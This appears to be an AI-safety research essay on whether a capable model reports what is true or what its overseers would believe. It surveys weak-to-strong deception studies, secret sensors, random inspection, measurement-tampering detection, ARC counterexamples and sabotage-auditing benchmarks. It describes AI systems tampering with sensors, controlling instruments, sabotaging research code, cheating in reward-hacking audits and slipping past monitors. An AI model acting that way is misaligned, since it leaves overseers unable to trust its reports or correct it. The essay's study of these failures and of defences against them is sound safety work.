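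Yang and colleagues conclude that strong models may deceive weak ones, and other researchers have accepted this. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, treats it as established and proposes letting the strong model decide when it needs the weak labels.

But a positive score doesn't show that the student was picking out questions its supervisor couldn't judge. If only the strong model can answer 30% of the questions, random mistakes would also give a score of about 0.3. A stronger student can answer more of these questions, so its score would rise even if its behaviour stayed the same. Yang and colleagues recognise this problem, but argue that stronger students must also be more inclined to deceive, because with one of their supervisors the score rose faster than the share of such questions.

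A simpler explanation for the faster rise is that the labels guide the student less where the supervisor is unsure. In the reward modelling version, the labels include the supervisor's confidence. If the supervisor is 95% sure which response is harmless, the label pushes the student firmly towards that response, but if it is 55% sure, the label barely pushes the student at all. A competing goal would therefore do most damage on questions where the supervisor is unsure, even if the student had learned nothing about what its supervisor knows. When the student sees only the supervisor's choices, the labels on those questions are still a weaker guide to harmlessness, because the supervisor is presumably wrong more often there.

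The two remedies Yang and colleagues tried also fit this explanation. Using only correct labels that the supervisor was confident about left the student with no guidance on the questions its supervisor didn't understand, and it didn't reduce the score. Having the weak model train an intermediate model, which then trained the strong one, reduced the score somewhat. An intermediate model would be sure about more questions.

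Yang and colleagues also found a similar pattern of mistakes in students with no competing goal. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the cause is deception or simply that the supervisor's labels contain more errors on those questions. All the models in the study are now old, and most were small.

Whatever the cause, an owner would be in danger if a model's bad behaviour were concentrated where she couldn't see it. This danger is different from human simulation, because a faithful simulator of an unsure supervisor would give an unsure answer, while these students confidently chose harmful responses or at least leaned towards them.

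Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measure a related failure more directly. They calculate the share of the strong model's errors on which it is confidently wrong while the weak model is close to undecided. With a margin of 0.1, an error counts if the strong model gives the right answer less than a 40% chance and the weak model gives it between 40% and 60%. A strong model with 50 such errors out of 200 scores 0.25.

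They call these cases blind spots, which is confusing here because people in a blind spot aren't uncertain, as the supervisor is in these cases. A student that copied its supervisor's confidence exactly would always score zero, even if it copied many confident mistakes. So this measure separates a student's own overconfidence from errors it inherited, and can't by itself detect a human simulator.

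Osooli and colleagues found that these errors were most strongly associated with high variance in the strong model's scores, across four training methods and two sets of human preferences about chatbot responses. They suggest using this variance as an early warning. How closely the strong and weak models' scores moved together was less informative. The failure matters for the mild view because it removes doubt that people would have had.

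### A wrong label and a hidden danger

Copying a wrong label differs from concealing a hazard. A student that learns to call a gloomy film review cheerful has made a mistake, but the mistake endangers nobody, and the student may not represent the right answer internally. Most of these experiments measure only whether the answer was wrong.

The usual score also gives every question the same weight. Suppose a supervisor answers 6,000 of 10,000 questions correctly, the ceiling is 9,000 and the student gets 8,400. The student has recovered 80% of the gap, which would be an excellent result, but it is still 600 correct answers short of the ceiling. The score is the same whether the shortfall is in film reviews or includes every program with a dangerous flaw.

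These experiments also satisfy most of the mild view's conditions by design. The supervisor and the student face the same questions, nobody chose the questions because they look good to the supervisor, and nobody cancels an inspection because of an answer. For instance, Burns and colleagues trained reward models but didn't use them to train another AI. They list that step as future work, since a reward model that is right on most ordinary examples could still have errors that a search would find and exploit.

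A closer test would use human supervisors and real hazards. Researchers could plant flaws in programs, check that reviewers usually miss them, and train a strong model on the reviewers' verdicts. They could then ask the model whether each program is safe and, separately, ask it to break into the program. If the model broke into programs it had called safe, that would show it could find hazards it didn't report. If it also approved dangerous programs more often than the reviewers did, it would be adding harm. The researchers could plant only flaws they understood, so the test wouldn't cover anything like the obscure fact about transistors.

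## Checks that limit the harm

Until somebody runs such a test, a company with a very capable model won't know whether the model is a human simulator. The company can still try to maintain the mild view's four conditions. If it succeeds, then even if the model is a human simulator, the company will be no worse off than it would be with human advisers.

### Keeping verdicts out of the search

The second condition is that nobody selected the cases for looking good to people. The simplest way to restore it is to stop using the model's verdicts as scores, so that engineers, or some process that ignores approval, choose a plan and the model only evaluates it. If one plan in 100 tampers with the camera, the owner's risk stays at 1%, compared with 63% when the AI picks the best-looking of 100 plans.

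This rule is easy to break without noticing. If engineers revise a plan until the model stops objecting, they are searching for its approval too, only more slowly. So is a company that promotes whichever teams get their designs approved. The rule also makes the AI much less useful, because the owner of the vault built it to search through plans she couldn't have thought of.

A compromise is to pick at random from the best-scoring tenth of the plans. If 1% of all plans involve tampering, at most 10% of the plans in that tenth can involve it, however many plans the AI considers. The owner gives up some quality but limits her risk. That limit depends on how common tampering is among all the plans. If one plan in ten involves tampering, every plan in the best-scoring tenth might involve it.

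*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal overview of the Alignment Research Center's work, describes a more ambitious goal called decoupled feedback. The AI would do what the user will eventually judge to be good, without influencing the user into judging it favourably. The researcher calls this a real technical problem, but says the center has recently spent very little time on what an AI should be aligned to.

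### Asking only what people could check

A company could accept only plans and programs that a competent person can follow. This would restore the first condition, that the model faces the same cases as human advisers, and avoid the extra danger from AI-written code whose flaws no reviewer would recognise.

The model has to be limited to situations where people could find out whether its answers were right. Limiting it to plain questions isn't enough. Christiano and colleagues think that answers to plain, concrete questions might be all we need to deploy powerful AI safely. For example, if a man on camera looks the same as he did yesterday, they want to know whether he is the same man or a lookalike, but the AI needn't explain how he was replaced. A human simulator gets this kind of question wrong when the lookalike is good enough.

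People will sometimes think they can check an AI's answer when they can't. A doctor in 1980 would have said she could check an explanation of what causes ulcers. By the standard of the mild view, this mistake is fairly harmless, because she would have given her patients the same wrong explanation without the model. The mistake is more serious if an AI writes a short, tidy program that reviewers think they understand but that contains a flaw no human programmer would have written.

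### Inspectors and late answers

The fourth condition failed earlier when a manager cancelled the inspection of 1,000 approved programs, thinking 0.11% of them were unsafe when 10% were.

She could have discovered this without inspecting them all. An inspector who catches 60% of unsafe programs should find about six in a random sample of 100, and has a 0.2% chance of finding none. If the manager's figure had been right, the inspector would probably have found none. The sample costs $1 million instead of $10 million, and finding one or two unsafe programs would be enough to bring back full inspections.

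The inspector has to check a random sample of programs, because if she checks only the model's low-confidence verdicts, she will miss its high-confidence mistakes. She should also reach her own verdict before she sees the model's. Neither step helps if she can't recognise the flaw.

People eventually learn the answers to some other questions, such as whether a tumour was cancerous or whether a bridge held. A company that records the model's answers can later check whether those given as "95% sure" were right 95% of the time, and on which subjects they weren't. This helps restore the third condition, that doubt tracks error.

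The recorded questions can also help show whether the company's model is a direct translator or a simulator of experts. Experts will turn out to have been confidently wrong on some of them. A simulator of those experts would have got nearly all of these wrong too, while a direct translator would have got many right. The test only works if the model answered before anyone knew the experts were wrong, because otherwise it could be repeating the correction.

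Rare failures take a very long time to measure this way. If the model makes no mistakes on 300 questions, its error rate could still be 1%. Ruling out an error rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 questions without a mistake. The true answers to some questions are also never discovered. If the fake diamond is good enough, the owner will go on recording "safe" for the rest of her life. Developers who trained a model on such records would be teaching it to predict what people will eventually believe, which is better than simulating today's expert but still means simulating a person.

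### Cameras the AI doesn't know about

Extra sensors make tampering harder, and they help most when the search for plans ignores them. Suppose the owner installs a second camera that would expose 80% of the tampering plans that look perfect on the first camera. One plan in 100 still tampers, tampering looks better than any honest plan, and the AI picks the best of 1,000 plans.

If the second camera's footage is part of the score, the AI needs a plan that fools both cameras. One plan in 500 does this, so the chance that such a plan wins is about 86%. If the second camera is secret, the winning plan almost certainly tampers, but the second camera exposes the tampering four times out of five, so the owner's chance of being fooled falls to 20%.

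After an alarm, she should stop and change how the AI chooses plans. If she instead throws out the exposed plan and reruns the search until the secret camera shows nothing wrong, more than 99.9% of the plans she ends up accepting will tamper and fool both cameras. This happens because the search now also selects for plans that look fine on the secret camera.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) describes how an AI might notice the secret sensor, or guess where it is from what the owner has done before. The AI doesn't have to be certain, because it can predict what such a sensor would show and how a person would react. If the owner uses the secret footage to label training examples, she may just get a better human simulator, which predicts every sensor's readings and reports what a person would conclude from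 all of them.

Current audits of AI models suggest that it is hard to disguise a test as real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how well transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, pass for real use. In audits for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, the average "realism win rate" was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The added realism doesn't seem to have changed the models' behavior in this case, since they cheated about as often in the more realistic audits.

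In a related proposal, the owner would install sensors in random places, train a model to predict each sensor's reading from its description, and then ask the model about many imaginary sensors. The Alignment Research Center points out that every description in training belonged to a real sensor. A predictor that models the world well may treat a description of a sensor that doesn't exist as a sign that something odd has happened to the data, rather than as a request to imagine one. The right answer is also unclear, because if the AI would have found and tampered with any sensor in that position, the tampered reading is arguably the correct prediction.

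### Experiments after the fact

An owner who is still worried could run an experiment after the AI has acted. For example, a second AI might show her how to build an X-ray machine that reveals the vault is empty. Like a secret camera, the machine would give her evidence that wasn't factored into the search.

The instruments may not be trustworthy, though. If the AI controls whatever records the result, every experiment will come out as expected. In the most extreme case the Alignment Research Center considers, tiny machines have replaced everything in the room and imitate the result of any test. If the owner broke an egg, the machines would make a cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk.

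The second AI can also cause false alarms. It might propose an "experiment" that does the tampering itself, which would give the owner alarming evidence about a room where nothing had been tampered with. One could try to allow for this by counting steps, on the theory that exposing a fake should take fewer steps than creating one. The center gives a counterexample. Suppose an AI spends 10*N* + 100 steps tampering and leaves a fake that takes *N* steps to expose.

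- With *N* = 10, it tampers for 200 steps and the owner can expose it in 10. Faking the same evidence in an honest room would take at least 100 steps, so the quick discovery means something.
- With *N* = 200, it tampers for 2,100 steps and exposing it takes 200. By this measure, the room with the most tampering looks safer than an honest one.

Another hope is that successful tampering resembles failed tampering. A thief who knows how to put a perfect picture on the camera could, with a small change, put up one that is obviously wrong. So perhaps the owner can recognise dangerous plans by their similarity to plans that fail visibly. The center replies that, for some plans, any small change might prevent the tampering entirely instead of making it visible. For example, an AI could install a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code it fixed in advance.

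### Learning from tampering that half worked

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tested whether failed tampering can help people detect successful tampering. They turned the vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a Diamond object, and a protector and a robber each run some code. Three measurements then check how shiny and how hard the contents are, and whether the printed list includes the word "Diamond".

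In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector has already rewritten the functions that report shine and print the list, so all three measurements are positive. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, the measurements are positive because the diamond is there.

The training data consist of a trusted set of 5,000 simple programs, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set of 20,000 programs that may include more unusual actions. All three measurements are positive and correct in 40% of the untrusted programs, positive and fake in 10%, and negative in 35%. In the remaining 15%, the measurements disagree. A detector receives the programs and the measurements, but no labels showing which positives are fake.

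A language model first learns to predict the measurements. The task is then to turn it into a detector that scores real positives higher than fake ones. Roger and colleagues report the AUROC, which is how often the detector does this for a randomly chosen pair of one real and one fake positive. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

They tried two simple methods for comparison. One trains the model only on trusted examples. The other trains it on all the examples, with the measurements as labels, so it learns to predict whether all the measurements will look good, which makes it much like a human simulator.

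The more interesting methods mostly use a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* teaches the probe to tell trusted examples from those in which the measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests that somebody tampered and only partly succeeded, and the hope is that successful tampering looks similar inside the model.
- *Dirtiness probing* teaches it to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes look stranger than real positives.
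- *Probing after concept erasure* first removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive, and then trains the probe on the trusted examples. Real and fake positives look alike in the measurements, so something else has to separate them.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* trains the whole model to predict each measurement on every example, but leaves the untrusted positives out when it learns to predict whether all the measurements are positive.

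On the diamond programs, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The first two could also be set to let through about 5% of the fakes, and actually let through 3.8% and 3.5%. Results were worse on the other three datasets.

| Data | Measurements | How a result can be fake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | Shine, hardness and printed contents | Code changes what the checks report | Four methods beat the simple ones |
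| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and transaction records | The AI fools the auditor | Evidence of tampering worked best, but was far from perfect |
| Texts edited by conditional rules | Three properties of the edited text | Other edits produce the same properties | Evidence of tampering and dirtiness beat the simple methods |
| Programming problems | Five to ten test cases | A wrong program passes them all | Nothing clearly beat the simple methods |

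The paper contradicts itself about how close the best methods came to matching a probe trained on the true answers. For the diamond programs, one passage says that none came close and another says that four did. The accompanying blog post, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, says that no technique was reliably as good as that probe.

Even 0.93 offers less protection than it appears to. Roger and colleagues used fixed examples, and no AI was trying to evade the detectors. If a detector misses 3.8% of fakes and its verdict becomes part of the score, the search only has to cover about 26 times as many plans to reach the same risk.

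Roger and colleagues think that asking a chatbot directly, without a probe, would solve at least some of their data sets. They expect this to fail once models know things that people don't, because the model will then probably answer with what humans would think. We may therefore learn little about a model that answers as a human simulator from a benchmark that people can solve by asking.

The benchmark is now old, and it doesn't seem to have caught on quickly. A later reviewer of the blog post found that only two papers had cited it. The reviewer also doubted that anyone can build reliable enough measurements for most of the important tasks we want AI to do. The Alignment Research Center had hoped for a more general method that would detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons. According to an overview by a researcher at the center, this work is mostly on hold, and nobody there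 seems able to explain how the method would work.

Redwood Research's *research sabotage in ml codebases* (2026) tested auditors on more realistic material, asking people and AI models to look for sabotage in machine learning research code. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors were too suspicious, because honest code also contains bugs and odd decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 was too trusting, and usually put the chance of sabotage below 50% even when it had proposed the right fix. The human auditors also differed in how suspicious they were in general, which made their combined ratings less useful.

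A blog post about the benchmark, Intelligibberish's *When AI Sabotages Science, We Catch It Less Than Half the Time* (2026), reports an AUROC of 0.77 and that auditors found the right fix 42% of the time. It concludes that 58% of sabotaged experiments pass review. That conclusion seems too strong, because an auditor can reject suspicious code without knowing how to fix it. But auditors this unreliable can't replace the other checks.

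### Correcting for what people believe

Another approach is to assume that people will be fooled and try to correct their feedback afterwards. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) mentions an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If we knew they believed the hand had grasped it, we could reward grasping instead of hovering.

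The correction that Lang tested with other colleagues in 2024 required a probability for everything that might have happened. Lang and Forré think it is more realistic that people think in features, such as "the diamond is safe". For each feature:

True value = sum of (how far the feature is really present × how much the person values it)

Rating = sum of (how far she believes the feature is present × how much she values it)

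Suppose the owner cares about two features, a safe diamond and an undisturbed room. She watches a clip, believes both are present, and rates it 10. We learn only that the two are worth 10 together. In a second clip, she believes the diamond is safe but sees the room is wrecked, and she rates it 8. Now we know the safe diamond is worth 8 and the undisturbed room 2. A plan that replaces the diamond with a perfect fake and leaves the room undisturbed is therefore worth 2, even though she would rate it 10.

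The second clip was essential because, with only the first, the fake could be worth anything. Lang and Forré prove that the correction leaves no ambiguity if the person's beliefs about the clips, added and subtracted in the right proportions, can reproduce every combination of features that could really occur. Here, subtracting the second belief from the first gives "no diamond, tidy room", the combination we needed.

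The correction requires a list of the features the owner cares about, an account of what she believes when she sees each clip, and knowledge of which features each plan really has. The last requirement is a serious problem, because somebody has to know already that the plan swaps the diamond, and that is what the owner wanted the AI to tell her.

Lang and Forré admit that nobody can write down a person's features exactly. They show that a substitute for the true account will do if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true account allows. This holds, for example, if a linear translation turns the substitute's features into the person's and agrees with what the person believes. They suggest building the substitute from a large AI model, since researchers have had some success in translating such models' internal activity into features people understand. They haven't tested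 this and call the proposal preliminary.

A human simulator would be useful here, because the correction requires a good prediction of what the owner believes. An AI could openly supply that prediction, as long as something else reported what had really happened.

### Which failures should rule out a check

Christiano and colleagues say that if adding sensors works, that is "at best an empirical contingency". They dislike the idea of a vault whose owner needs ever more cameras to guard against her own AI. They also worry that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability could fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and no time to find another.

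This is why they reject a method if they find a single plausible counterexample. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* applies this standard to 197 proposals. One prize-winning idea concerns a robber who puts up a screen showing a picture of the diamond, a little faster on each attempt. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames of the footage, so nobody can see it happen. A human simulator would suddenly change its answer from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing had changed in the room. A direct translator would keep saying "stolen", so training could penalise sudden changes in the answer.

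The center objects that a predictor might represent the world in sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change inside the model but describes a very different world. This shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work. But somebody testing a real model could film the robber at ten speeds and check the model's answers.

The center claims only that its counterexamples are possible, and says that the hopes behind these checks may hold in practice. A research group looking for a permanent solution has good reason to ignore a method that might fail later, but a company that has to decide this year whether to keep its inspectors should care more about how much harm they prevent.

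If an AI's plans contain 100 hazards, five of which no check could reveal, and three independent checks each catch 60% of the other 95, about 11 hazards get through. Ten such checks would leave about five, and adding more would not lower that number. The practical reason to use checks is that three of them stop about 89 hazards. Christiano and colleagues are worried about the five that no check could reveal, especially if better AI raises their number to 50.

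Whether five is tolerable depends on what they can do. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a power plant. Most of its likely failures would be concrete and show up quickly, such as buying electricity instead of generating it, or hacking the meters. Later measurements could catch these, and the company could correct the AI. But later measurements can't undo an action that is catastrophic the first time, and they don't help much with work such as AI safety research if people can recognise good research only once the whole problem has been solved.

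The company can also lose the benefit of its checks if good results persuade it to let the AI carry out more plans. With ten times as many plans, it will have about 110 undetected hazards instead of 11.

| Check | Same cases as human advisers | Not selected for looking good | Doubt tracks error | No extra trust or cancelled checks | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep verdicts out of the search for plans | No | Yes | No | No | People revise plans until the model approves |
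| Allow only what people can check | Yes | No | Partly | No | A plan looks simple but isn't |
| Inspect a random sample | No | No | Partly | Yes | Inspectors can't recognise the flaw |
| Compare with answers known later | No | No | Yes | Partly | The failure is rare, or never comes to light |
| Extra and secret sensors | No | Partly | No | No | The AI allows for them, or the owner searches until they show nothing |
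| Experiments after the fact | No | Partly | No | No | The AI controls the instruments |
| Tampering detection | No | Partly | No | No | The search finds plans that the detector misses |
| Correct ratings for people's beliefs | No | Yes, if the beliefs cover every case | No | No | Nobody knows what the plan really does |
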